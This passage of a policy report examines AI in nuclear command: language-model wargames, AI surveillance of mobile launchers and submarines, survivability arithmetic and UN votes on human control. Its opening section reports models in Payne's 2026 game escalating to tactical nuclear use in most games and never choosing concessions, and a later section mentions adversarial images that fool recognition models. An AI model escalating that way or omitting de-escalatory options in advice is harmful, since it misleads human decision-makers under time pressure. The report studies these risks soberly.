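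Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, used newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the Cold War rivals, in 21 games with 329 turns in all. On every turn both models assessed the situation, predicted the rival's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To represent accidents, the game occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, and the rival could not tell that this had happened.

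The models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are designed for limited use on or near a battlefield, in 95% of the games. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. No model chose any of the eight available actions that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because of accidents.

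Deadlines seemed to make a large difference. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. It lost all of its open-ended games and won 75% of those with a deadline. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain part of the change.

The 95% figure reflects the rules of the game as much as the models. Under Payne's rules, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side won by gaining enough of it. No player had voters, allies or a family to lose. The exact percentages are also uncertain because there were only 21 games, and the companies have since released newer models that may behave differently.

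Payne's results do not show how often leaders with AI advisers would use nuclear weapons. In his game, the model played a leader trying to win a contest, and no person reviewed its choice. People advised by a model can reject its advice or ask for something else, such as the option least likely to start a war. Payne also notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions.

Some of the behaviour could still carry over. A model that never chooses a concession may put concessions at the bottom of a ranked list or leave them out, and a president with six minutes to decide is unlikely to ask what is missing. If deadlines push a model towards escalation, its advice might change when a planner tells it how little time remains. A model's reasoning may also be sounder than its conclusion. In one game, Gemini wrote that its rival's pattern of "crying wolf" might conceal a real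 strike, then predicted only a threat, and lost to a nuclear attack. A staff officer might have noticed the danger by reading the whole explanation, but would not have seen it from the prediction alone.

A direct test would be to give the same crisis to several teams of officers, some with a model's advice and some without, and compare their decisions. Neither Payne's games nor the aircraft experiments did this. Until someone does, the case for language models is much stronger in peacetime planning than in a crisis. Planners who use a model to explore how a conflict might escalate, as Peters suggests, have months to question its output. The specialists at the Federation of American Scientists meeting were also less worried about output that people could check without time pressure. They noted that AI analysis might encourage leaders to decide faster, and that governments could give leaders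 more time by other means, such as changing doctrine.

### The human check in the three postures

The value of a human decision depends on how much time a state's posture allows and on what information the decision-maker can see. The American president has the least time of the three countries' leaders if the United States chooses to launch its land-based missiles before an attack destroys them. In Gates's account, Brzezinski put the time for ordering retaliation at three to seven minutes. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, argued that the safeguards weakened once war plans included this early launch option in the late 1970s, because the older practice was to confirm that an attack was under way or had already landed.

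In those few minutes the president can hardly check anything, but the officers on watch can, as they did in 1979. The American promise to keep a human in the loop when informing the president is therefore much more valuable if it means an officer who sees the satellite and radar data separately than if it means one who approves the assessment of a model that has already combined them. A president who doubts a warning can also wait, because submarines at sea could still retaliate after an attack.

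China is moving towards the same problem with less experience. Under early warning counterstrike, a false alarm that would once have caused only minor disruption could start a war. Using radars alongside its satellites should help a great deal, as the second sensor does in the example, provided that China keeps their errors independent. But its officers have had only a few years to learn how the new satellites fail. Petrov doubted his equipment and said so. Nobody outside China knows whether a duty officer in its highly centralised system would do the same, or would even see anything other than the final assessment. Participants at the Federation's meeting thought that Xi, who has concentrated power in himself, would have to be willing to trust an AI's judgement before it could play much of a role. That might slow its adoption.

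India's posture protects the human decision best because its government would wait for a nuclear explosion before retaliating. Its leaders would not have to decide whether a warning is real, and they could take hours to question a list of options, whether people or AI drew it up.

India's patience reduces the risk that it will launch by mistake, but India could still react to a false warning by sending out its mobile missiles or fitting warheads to them. Pakistan might take these precautions for preparations to attack. Soviet leaders had a similar fear about the American alarms. Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the one in November 1979 was "fraught with a tremendous danger". After the alarms of June 1980, reporters asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and respond in kind, setting off a chain reaction. An official could only hope that the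 Soviet Union had safeguards as good as the American ones.

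## Whether AI surveillance endangers the forces meant for retaliation

An enemy that used AI to find enough of China's or India's missile launchers and submarines could destroy that country's ability to retaliate, even with people ordering and carrying out the strike. A no-first-use pledge is credible only if enough weapons would survive such a strike. A government that doubted its weapons would survive would have to choose in a crisis between firing early and perhaps losing the ability to fire at all.

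AI surveillance that can find retaliatory forces may worry Beijing and New Delhi more than autonomous launch systems do. Either government can choose not to build such a system, but neither can stop another country from improving its surveillance. Promises of human control do not help, because they do not cover surveillance. An American analyst could check every satellite image by hand, comply fully with US policy, and still find a Chinese launcher.

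### From sensor data to a target

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to see, recognise and track it, then hit it before it moves away. AI helps mainly with recognition and tracking.

Observing launchers from space is getting cheaper. *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* (Fetter and Sankaran, 2024) estimates that camera satellites can observe the ground during only about 30% of hours, because they need daylight and fairly clear skies. Using hourly weather data for four American submarine and bomber bases, it finds that all four would be visible at once less than 1% of the time. Radar satellites work at night and through cloud, but in 2007 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that designing and building 21 of them would cost $33 billion to $46 billion. The Finnish company ICEYE now makes small ones for $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers ground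 at about a hundredth of the rate of the 2007 design, so matching those 21 satellites would take roughly 2,100 small ones, at $10 billion to $21 billion before launch costs.

Analysts could not look at all the images from such a fleet, so software would have to pick out the launchers. Suppose 50 launchers are on the roads among 100,000 lorries of similar size. A model that recognises 99% of the launchers and mislabels 0.1% of the lorries would flag about 50 launchers and 100 lorries, so about two-thirds of its detections would be false.

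Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force test, reported in 2021, of a program trained to spot a single missile seen at an angle. When testers gave it a view of several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right 25% of the time but estimated its success rate at 90%. Image recognition has improved much since then, so the 25% figure is a poor guide to current models. The false confidence is a more lasting problem. A country can keep its best camouflage for wartime, so an attacker might not learn how well its model worked until the attack had begun. The defender could also prepare without a copy of the attacker's model. Researchers have built misleading images by experimenting on a substitute model, and images that fool one model often fool others.

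The attacker then has to follow each launcher. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) cites an estimate that satellite passes 24 minutes apart, combined with drones and other aircraft, could be enough to track launchers in real time. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour would cover 16 kilometres between passes. AI might narrow the search by learning which roads and hiding places crews prefer. Satellites can also locate a launcher by its radio signals, but Fetter and Sankaran think a defender could cheaply set up hundreds of decoy transmitters for each real one and use AI to generate convincing radio traffic.

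Even a perfect track of a mobile launcher can go out of date before a missile arrives. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* describes mobile launchers as easy to destroy once an attacker has accurate, current positions. But long-range ballistic missiles take 20 to 40 minutes to arrive, and American warheads cannot manoeuvre after the missile releases them, about ten minutes into the flight. The United States has also chosen not to let its nuclear missiles receive new target data after launch because it fears that an enemy would interfere with the link.

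The alternative is to barrage everywhere the launcher could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take from several to a dozen warheads for a launcher confined to one road, and at least several dozen for one that could use many roads or drive off-road. At three dozen each, attacking 50 launchers would require 1,800 warheads, slightly more than the United States has deployed.

### Submarines

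Submarines are harder to find. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which a radar satellite might detect, but only if its operators already knew where to look. Fetter and Sankaran find that a submarine travelling at five knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable surface waves.

AI could be more useful for combining faint signals from many kinds of sensor. In the podcast interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, the two analysts accept that this could help locate submarines, but stress that the ocean is vast and noisy and that an attacker would have to find every submarine at the same time. Missing even one submarine could leave the enemy with enough warheads to destroy many cities.

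China's submarines are an exception, for reasons that have little to do with AI. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes China's six missile submarines as roughly a hundred times noisier than American and Russian ones. In a crisis, the Chinese submarines would probably have to stay in protected waters near home, where even their newest missile cannot reach most of the United States.

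### How many launchers would survive

The chance of destroying a whole force depends on its size as well as the attacker's skill. Suppose an attacker finds and destroys each launcher with probability *p*, and that destroying one does not change the chance of destroying another. The chance of destroying all *n* launchers is then *pⁿ*. The first three rows of the table apply this formula, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

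| Hypothetical force | Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance of destroying all | Average number of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 launchers | 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 50 launchers | 90% | 0.5% | 5 |
| 50 launchers | 99% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 50 launchers, with shared failures | 99% in four cases out of five, 54% in the fifth | 48% | 5 |
| 50 launchers, each with a one-in-four chance of moving away in time | 67.5% | Almost zero | 16 |
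| 50 launchers among 150 decoys, with weapons for 100 targets | 45% | Almost zero | 27 or 28 |

Having many launchers protects a force well against a good attacker but poorly against an excellent one. Raising the attacker's success rate against each launcher from 90% to 99% increases the chance of destroying all 50 from 1 in 200 to better than even. That improvement is hard to achieve because the attacker must see, recognise, track and hit each launcher. If these four steps were equally likely to succeed, each would have to work 97.4% of the time to reach 90% overall, and 99.75% of the time to reach 99%.

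The weakest assumption is that the attacker's chances against each launcher are independent. One model would probably search for every launcher, so camouflage that hid one might hide all fifty. In the row with shared failures, the average success rate is still 90%, but the chance of destroying every launcher rises from 0.5% to 48%. In the one case out of five when the system performs badly, about 23 launchers survive. Shared failures make both complete success and disaster more likely for the attacker, who cannot know beforehand which to expect, and the defender cannot rely much on the average either.

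Movement and decoys help the defender much more reliably. A decoy works only while the attacker's model cannot distinguish it from a launcher, so better recognition would make decoys less useful. A defender can also disguise the real launchers. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a long-range missile that would travel in a vehicle that looked exactly like an ordinary articulated lorry. The country had hundreds of thousands of such lorries.

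Even a 60% chance of destroying all of an enemy's nuclear weapons leaves a 40% chance of nuclear retaliation. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* argues that a low probability of one weapon surviving could be enough to deter an attack. The defender's planners may want a larger margin, since surviving missiles must also receive a launch order, work properly and get past missile defences.

### What the recent evidence supports

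CSIS applied a 2020 model by Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, to an American nuclear strike on China's long-range missiles. With China's present force, no silo-based missile would be expected to survive. If China filled its new silos with ready missiles over the next decade, two or three would be expected to survive. Satellites can easily photograph silos, so finding them requires no AI.

Mobile missiles are more likely to survive, but only if they leave their garrisons in time. In the 2030s, an American attack might leave a much larger Chinese force on high alert with at most 22 launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads. CSIS assumes that American surveillance will keep improving and takes its detection probabilities from Wu's study. The result depends on those probabilities and is not evidence that anyone has achieved them. CSIS also considers such an attack too dangerous to attempt, partly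 because it would use up warheads the United States needs to deter Russia.

The best recent wartime test is Israel's June 2025 campaign against Iran's conventional missiles. Israel claims to have destroyed 120 launchers, about a third of Iran's force, and CSIS attributes the result to years of spying, drones smuggled into the country and precision strikes. At that rate, an attack on 50 nuclear launchers would leave 33 intact. But Iran's missile fire fell much further than its launcher count, from 150 missiles in the first two waves to a few dozen in the next ones. Attacks can evidently suppress retaliation without finding most of the launchers, though an attacker could hardly accept dozens of nuclear missiles in return. After repeated rounds of strikes, American intelligence still estimated in November 2026 that Iran had up to 2,500 missiles, and officials told reporters that the exact number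 was hard to track, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says*.

Specialists disagree about how vulnerable this makes mobile nuclear missiles. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), published by the Foreign Policy Research Institute in the United States, found that the ability to attack them was growing. Thomas MacDonald of the Carnegie Endowment modelled how radar satellites and other sensors could work together. In *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, however, MacDonald argues that simple changes in how crews operate can easily keep the missiles survivable today, and that technical countermeasures can do so into the near future.

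These conclusions are more compatible than they seem. MacDonald's conclusion is about what a defender can do, while CSIS's low estimates depend heavily on China continuing to keep its launchers in garrisons. For now, the evidence suggests that a defender has the advantage if it uses the available methods to hide its forces.

That could change if AI speeds up research itself. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale argues that AI-assisted research could make it practical to design and deploy systems that locate both submarines and mobile launchers. Rapid recent progress in AI makes this harder to dismiss than it would have been in 2024. A new detection method would still need sensors in orbit or at sea, probably in large numbers, and rivals would have some chance to notice them and adapt.

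### Chinese and American fears

Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng argued in their 2018 study for Tsinghua University that AI could cause instability long before it made a disarming strike possible. As Saalman summarises it, AI need only weaken the credibility of retaliation to do this, not destroy the whole basis of deterrence between major powers. They wrote that American work on tracking mobile launchers had increased Chinese and Russian concern, and they feared that stealthy uncrewed weapons would make an attack seem less risky. Leaders on both sides would then feel more pressure to strike first, and could face a choice between attacking too early and losing the war.

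This is the most important argument in the dispute because it implies that a government's beliefs about the technology matter as much as the technology itself. In the table, better AI might raise an attacker's actual success rate from 50% to 70%, which would still leave the defender with 15 of its 50 launchers. But if the defender believed the rate was 99%, it would act as though it was about to lose nearly all of them.

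Chen and Zhu thought the problem could be solved. They suggested attacking or deceiving the enemy's sensors and building silos that could better withstand a first strike. The CSIS figures weaken the case for stronger silos, at least against accurate American nuclear warheads. Deception is more promising because it disrupts the recognition step, on which every later step depends.

Other Chinese writers see a broader threat. The Jamestown Foundation reports that Chinese analysts see a threat to China's ability to retaliate even in American decisions to put AI into parts of NC3. Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao (2025), in *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, argue that American military AI could prompt pre-emptive nuclear strikes and an arms race. They recommend, among other things, that China greatly improve its own "intelligentised" forces, which would add to the arms race they describe.

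Americans have a similar fear about their submarines. In May 2024 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, published a paper by R. Christenson on threats to the fleet. Saalman reports that Christenson pointed to advances in anti-submarine warfare that AI, quantum computing, better sensors and autonomous vehicles could strengthen. The United States has no mobile land-based missiles, and Christenson called such missiles "one potentially useful avenue to explore" as a supplement.

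The Livermore paper therefore proposes, as insurance, the kind of weapon that Chen and Zhu feared the United States could track. Both positions can be reasonable, because an attacker who has to find submarines and road-mobile missiles at the same moment needs two very different systems, and a breakthrough in finding one would not help find the other. Fetter and Sankaran's findings suggest that looking for submarines by their surface waves is unpromising, but they do not rule out finding them with underwater drones or better listening devices.

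Christenson's idea also has support outside the laboratory. In October 2023, a commission set up by Congress recommended that part of the future American land-based force be road-mobile, according to the Heritage Foundation (2024). The recommendation does not show that fear of AI was the motive. Heritage also quotes a separate study group, organised by Livermore, which justified mobility by the need to face two major nuclear rivals, Russia and China.

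### What a threatened government might do

Adding weapons helps a retaliatory force survive only if an enemy cannot find them. By the arithmetic above, going from 10 hidden launchers to 50 is very valuable against an attacker with a 90% success rate. CSIS expects China to add 350 silo launchers by the 2030s, but finds that they would barely increase the number of missiles that survive an attack. The silos would still force an enemy to use many warheads, and an empty silo that looked loaded would serve as a decoy.

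Dispersal does more for survival and costs less, since it means moving existing launchers out of their garrisons, but it has to happen before the attack. Fetter and Sankaran warn that satellites which cannot track launchers continuously might still detect preparations to move them. An enemy who expected war could then strike sooner, to hit the launchers before they left their garrisons.

Higher readiness means fitting warheads to missiles in peacetime and keeping crews on alert. China and India would both lose some of the safety of storing most warheads separately. The change might be larger for India, because its doctrine leaves time to assemble a response after a nuclear explosion. That time is useful only if the launchers, the warheads and the people who fit them together all survive.

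China could protect the missiles in even its most exposed silos by launching them on warning of an attack. CSIS makes this exception to its otherwise poor rating of the silos, though it counts only three Chinese early-warning satellites in orbit and thinks China would need a more robust system. Launching on warning also carries the risk of acting on a false alarm. By pushing China toward this policy, American AI that searches for Chinese launchers could shorten the time Chinese leaders have to decide, even without interfering with Chinese computers.

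AI surveillance could also encourage states to rely on AI themselves. Horowitz (2026) suggests that the less confident states are in their second-strike forces, the more likely they are to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. He presents this as an early impression, not an established pattern. The reasoning is plausible, since a government confident that its submarines would survive can wait for confirmation of an attack, while one that expects to lose its missiles within minutes may prefer a fast answer.

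Some responses to AI surveillance do not require a state to launch its weapons quickly. A state can use decoys and disguise, and it can put warning and communication equipment on hundreds of small satellites, which would be much harder to disable than a few large ones. Fetter and Sankaran expect this use of small satellites to strengthen deterrence. India could adopt such measures without changing its doctrine, and China could adopt them without launching on warning.

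### From the United States to Pakistan

The reaction could spread from one country to the next, and the evidence is strongest for the effect of the United States on China. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2018 Reuters report on a Pentagon effort to use AI to anticipate missile launches by North Korea and others and to find the launchers. Chinese scholars have said that they fear such tracking. China's government gave the survival of its forces as a motive in its 2025 white paper, but the claim that AI surveillance helped cause the build-up is an inference. CSIS notes that other experts attribute the new silos to a desire for status or nuclear superiority.

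China's response could then worry India. Fetter and Sankaran report that China had launched more than 400 satellites in two years as part of an effort to use them for military surveillance and targeting. They describe the purpose as mainly conventional, but satellites that can track American ships might also observe Indian missile bases. India has far fewer warheads than China, and a Chinese force on higher alert would give it less warning. Indian leaders would have good reason to respond with more mobile missiles, more submarine patrols or better surveillance of their own. No Indian official has publicly cited AI-aided Chinese surveillance as a reason for any of these steps, and India's 2003 doctrine names no adversary.

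Pakistan would have to judge India's new equipment by what it could do. A satellite or drone that India bought to watch Chinese launchers could also watch Pakistani ones, and Pakistan is a smaller country to search and Indian missiles would reach it much sooner. India's BrahMos strike near Pakistani nuclear command centres in May 2025 showed Pakistan that Indian precision weapons can reach such places. Since Pakistan already threatens early nuclear use, fear of losing its launchers might lead it to disperse them sooner or fire even earlier.

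The last step is the least documented and perhaps the most dangerous. Pakistan's possible reactions are inferred from geography and its stated willingness to use nuclear weapons first, not from any published statement about AI. Better surveillance would let India detect sooner that Pakistani launchers were leaving their bases, but India would still have to judge whether they were hiding or preparing to fire.

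## Whether the promises should become international rules

The United States, China and India could each abandon its promise of human control without breaking a treaty. Most other governments want a firmer commitment. On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed resolution 80/23, its first on AI in nuclear command, by 118 votes to 9 with 44 abstentions. None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for it. The United States voted against it, and China and India abstained, although all three say they agree with its central idea.

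### What the General Assembly asked for

Mexico drafted the resolution after consultations that began in July 2025. It assured the First Committee, which handles disarmament for the Assembly, that the text created no new process and had no budget implications, according to the automatic record in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) demands that "human control and oversight is maintained" over nuclear command systems, with or without AI, until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies that affirm this control, put it into practice, and rule out systems that "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use. It asks governments to tell international forums how they do this, but only voluntarily and as far as national security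 allows. It also calls for "common understandings" and confidence-building measures, and puts the subject on the agenda for the Assembly's next session, in autumn 2026. Although it uses the word "demands", the resolution is not legally binding.

The Assembly's text covers more than China or India has promised. Both countries have said that people will decide on nuclear use, whereas the Assembly wants human control over the whole command system, including warning software and communication links. The word "oversight" makes this less strict than it sounds, since a human who only monitors the system and can step in arguably provides it. But a government that accepted the text could no longer treat its warning software as separate from the decision on nuclear use.

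It is unclear whether the call to publish policies applies to India. The Assembly addressed it to "nuclear-weapon States", which under the NPT means only the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. India calls itself a nuclear-weapon state, but it could join the treaty only as a state without nuclear weapons, which it refuses to do.

### Refusing a text close to one's own policy

France spoke for itself, the United Kingdom and the United States to explain their votes when the First Committee approved the draft on 31 October. In their joint *Explanation of vote* (2025), the three governments object that the text "does not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI and repeat their commitment to human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use.

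This shows that the Trump administration accepted the broad wording of the American promise about six months before its report to the NPT conference left out "all actions critical to". A French diplomat read the statement, but the American delegate referred the committee to it three days later as a joint explanation, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). The omission in the 2026 report therefore looks even more likely to be a drafter's shortening of the text than a change of policy.

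The complaint about benefits is partly fair. The only benefits the resolution mentions concern disarmament, such as using AI to help verify it. It does not mention reducing false alarms, which is the best reason for putting AI into warning systems. But Australia and Switzerland made much the same complaint and voted for the resolution, while Japan made it and abstained, so the complaint alone cannot explain why the United States, Britain and France voted no.

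Russia's delegate argued that nuclear-armed states should discuss the subject first, mainly among themselves and as part of wider talks on strategic stability. The delegate added that any commitment would be speculative because governments had not agreed on what "AI" or "human control" meant.

China's reasons are harder to establish. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, report only that its reasoning was similar to that of the other nuclear-weapon states, but Russia and the three Western states gave different reasons. China's statement to the committee the day before the vote, about a Japanese resolution on disarmament, is a better clue. It objected to uniform standards for nuclear transparency and argued that states with different forces and policies should disclose different things. It would probably object to a request to publish doctrines and explain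 how they work in practice on the same grounds. By abstaining, China also avoided voting against a text that quotes Xi's agreement with Biden.

India called AI in nuclear command "a very complex subject" that needed more discussion, partly because governments do not share an understanding of the concepts. It also repeated its view that nobody should stigmatise a whole technology. The point about concepts is stronger, since the Assembly defines neither "control" nor "oversight". But the resolution calls on governments to develop common understandings, so India could have voted for it for the same reason.

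Pakistan abstained because it wanted the text to cover more. According to UN Transcripts, its delegate agreed that only humans should decide on nuclear use, but warned that AI decision support and fully autonomous systems, even when used outside nuclear command, could cause escalation in regions with nuclear weapons. Pakistan did not name India, though the warning fits the BrahMos strike near Pakistan's command centres five months earlier.

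Mennesson and Harjani suggest that the nuclear-weapon states were guarding against the expectations that even a non-binding resolution can create. A government that voted yes could expect to be asked every year which policy it had published and how it applied it. The votes on individual paragraphs support this reading. Eight states voted against even the paragraph that put the subject on the next agenda, and 44 abstained, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

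The sponsors had already weakened the text to attract these states. Egypt voted for it but regretted that Mexico had given up much of its ambition, only for the nuclear-weapon states to "turn their back". The response to this draft suggests that softening the wording further would not, on its own, win many of their votes.

### The American turn against UN rules on military AI

On the same day, the Assembly passed resolution 80/58, on military AI in general, by 167 votes to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The resolution arranged informal talks in Geneva on the opportunities and dangers of military AI and on proposals for rules. Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*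 that the United States had voted for a similar resolution in 2024.

In the United States' *Explanation of vote*, the Trump administration promises to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". It calls attempts to settle the future of AI at the UN a "gross violation of national sovereignty", but welcomes discussion of military AI elsewhere. Three days of informal talks would not have given the UN control over AI, so the administration was objecting to what they might lead to.

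The United States also opposed resolutions on subjects other than AI. It requested votes on several resolutions that members had recently approved without a vote, including one against an arms race in outer space, and then voted against them (Bjertén and Varella, 2025, *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*).

Comparing the two AI votes helps to separate the motives of the states that opposed 80/23.

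| State | Vote on 80/23 | Main reasons given | Opposed 80/58? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI | Yes |
| Britain and France | Against | Too little on the benefits of AI | No |
| Russia | Against | Premature; AI and human control lack agreed definitions | Yes |
| China | Abstained | Similar to other nuclear-weapon states, according to Mennesson and Harjani | No |
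| India | Abstained | Concepts not agreed; AI may improve nuclear command | No |
| Pakistan | Abstained | Too narrow; overlooks differences in what states disclose | No |

Britain and France accepted UN talks on military AI but not a UN demand about nuclear command, so a more balanced text might win their support. It would probably not win over the United States, which objects to the UN making any rules on AI. China and India did not vote against the wider resolution or abstain, so they may be easier to draw into general talks on military AI than into talks labelled nuclear.

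### Declarations outside the UN

The United States had earlier tried to set standards outside the UN. In February 2023 it launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a voluntary text that more than 50 states have endorsed. These states agree to review the legality of military AI, test it, train its users, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. China and India have not endorsed it. American officials had removed the sentence on nuclear weapons to win support, so the declaration would have little effect on nuclear command even if both joined. Its rules on testing and shutdown would still be useful for sensors and software that conventional and nuclear forces share.

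The United States announced the declaration at the first of three summits on responsible military AI, held in The Hague. China and the United States endorsed the general call to action issued there, but India did not. At the Seoul summit in September 2024, about 60 states, including the United States, endorsed the *Blueprint for Action*, which includes a sentence on nuclear decisions, but China and India did not.

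Support fell at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. Reuters reported that only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed its outcome. Those 35 included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine, but not the United States or China. The American refusal suggests that the Trump administration objects to more than the UN's role, since the summits are the kind of forum outside the UN that it had said it would welcome.

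### The diplomacy of 2026

The United States had a chance to repeat its promise at the NPT Review Conference that spring, but the conference ended without an agreed document. Such a document would not have bound India anyway, because India is not a party to the treaty.

Trump and Xi came closer to the subject in Shenzhen in November. The "major military actions" in Bessent's account must include a nuclear launch, but he did not describe any rule specific to nuclear command. The two leaders and Putin have promised talks on nuclear risks. Those talks could cover AI, though India would again be absent. They would suit Russia, which wants nuclear-armed states to discuss the matter first, and the United States, which prefers to negotiate outside the UN.

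The First Committee had AI in nuclear command on its agenda again that autumn. It is unclear whether the session changed any of the three states' positions.

Governments also met in Geneva in November to review the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. According to EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026), they left open whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. Such rules would not govern nuclear command, but they might cover the conventional versions of dual-capable missiles and include a definition of human control that nuclear diplomats could borrow.

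### For and against binding rules

A treaty would be harder to abandon than a promise made in a speech. A government can leave a treaty, but it usually has to give notice, which warns other states and gives them time to object. An officer or engineer told to build a forbidden system could also cite the treaty in refusing.

States without nuclear weapons can also argue that a mistaken nuclear war would harm them, yet they have no say in how anyone's command system works. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in September 2025 that "humanity's fate cannot be left to an algorithm", as Klare reports. Zimbabwe (2025) voted for the resolution as a demand for "total and uncompromised human control", but insisted that this did not permit the use of nuclear weapons.

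Russia and India object that nobody has defined the terms. This is a serious problem for a rule about AI in nuclear command as a whole, but states could avoid it by agreeing to a narrower rule that no nuclear weapon may be launched unless an authorised person orders that launch at the time. They would not have to define AI, because the rule would apply equally to a neural network and to a timer connected to a seismometer. It would also bar leaders from deciding in advance and leaving the launch to a machine.

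Another objection is that a rule might block safety improvements. A rule that required a person to approve every step could forbid software that rejects false missile tracks before they reach an officer. The narrow rule would allow such software, but it would also allow the software most likely to mislead a leader, so it would address only the less likely danger.

The United States has reason to worry about unequal compliance. It is the more open state, so a forbidden system would probably become public sooner there than in China. A rule that nobody could verify might therefore constrain the United States more in practice.

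Governments may have little reason to cheat on the narrow rule, though, because an automatic retaliation system deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret, perhaps because it was meant to reassure Soviet leaders that they could wait for proof of an attack. A government that feared for its own survival could cheat for the same reason.

The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons is a discouraging precedent. It has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union signed it and then built a huge secret weapons programme. Most other states complied, however, and China, India and the United States would give up much less under a ban on automatic launch, since none of them says it wants such a system. A narrow treaty therefore seems worthwhile even if nobody can verify compliance, as long as governments do not assume in their defence planning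 that everyone is complying.

### Why software is hard to verify

Past nuclear treaties mostly limited things that inspectors or satellites could count, such as missile silos, which take months to build and stay in place. An engineer can copy or replace a program in minutes, so inspectors who saw a program wait for an officer's approval would learn only how it was set up that day.

Cryptography could solve part of the problem. A government could give its rivals a digital fingerprint of a program, a short code that would stop matching if anyone altered the program. Inspectors could later check a copy against the fingerprint. A match would show that the copy was unaltered, but not that command posts were running it or that they had no second program.

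Inspection could also make an attack easier. To test a warning model properly, inspectors would have to learn what it does and doesn't classify as a missile attack. Their own government could then use this knowledge to hide a real attack or fake one. China, which already fears a disarming strike, would have particular reason to refuse inspection.

Governments disagree even about studying verification. In 2025 the General Assembly also set up a group of 21 experts on verifying nuclear disarmament, which is due to meet between 2027 and 2029. The United States and Russia cast the only two votes against it. The United States objected to the cost, which the UN secretariat estimated at about $845,000. Russia argued that it made no sense to develop verification methods before there was a specific treaty to verify. India voted for the group but wanted it to consist of government experts who decided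 by consensus. The group will deal with disarmament rather than software, but Russia's argument would apply to both. If states reject rules because nobody can verify them, and reject work on verification because there are no rules, they cannot start on either the rules or the means of verifying them.

Physical arrangements are easier to check than software. A government could show visitors a training copy of a launch post where two people must turn keys, without revealing anything about its live network. Storing warheads apart from missiles is better still, because software cannot launch a nuclear strike within minutes if crews must first fit the warheads, and satellites may see crews bringing the two together.

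India's annual resolution on reducing nuclear danger calls for this kind of lower readiness. In 2025 the Assembly passed it by 117 votes to 50, with 11 abstentions, after the United States, Britain and France asked for a vote. It had almost as many supporters as the resolution on AI but more than five times as many opponents, probably because it would require some states to change how they keep their forces.

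### What the three could do without a treaty

Each government could start with a fail-safe review of its own forces. Reviewers look for ways a fault, an intruder or a false warning could lead to a launch, and recommend repairs. The US Congress has already ordered an independent fail-safe review. China and India could conduct theirs in secret and announce only that they had done so.

To cover AI, reviewers would need to trace every program that feeds into the assessment of an attack, no matter who bought it, and have a separate team try to make each one produce false results. Rivals could not judge how well the reviews were done, so the reviews would do little to build trust between them. But each government would have its own reason to be thorough, since a mistaken launch would probably bring nuclear retaliation.

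Exchanging definitions would answer Russia and India's shared complaint. China has experience with this, having led the five NPT nuclear-weapon states in producing a glossary of nuclear terms in 2015. But a glossary can hide disagreements behind agreed phrases. Officials would reveal more by saying whether their promises allow particular hypothetical systems, such as one that retaliates automatically if the leaders are dead. They could answer without describing real equipment, and even a refusal would be informative.

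Launch notifications would directly help warning systems, because an unfamiliar event such as the first test of a new missile can mislead a trained model. All three states accept the principle. The United States and China each have a notification agreement with Russia, and India has one with Pakistan. China has no such agreement with the United States or India.

The agreement between India and Pakistan also covers only tests of ballistic missiles, not cruise missiles. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a BrahMos cruise missile into Pakistan and publicly admitted it only two days later. Extending the agreement to cruise missiles and requiring both countries to report accidental launches at once would be more useful than having governments announce when they introduce AI. Nobody could check such an announcement, and an enemy might learn from it when a warning system was new and its operators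 inexperienced.

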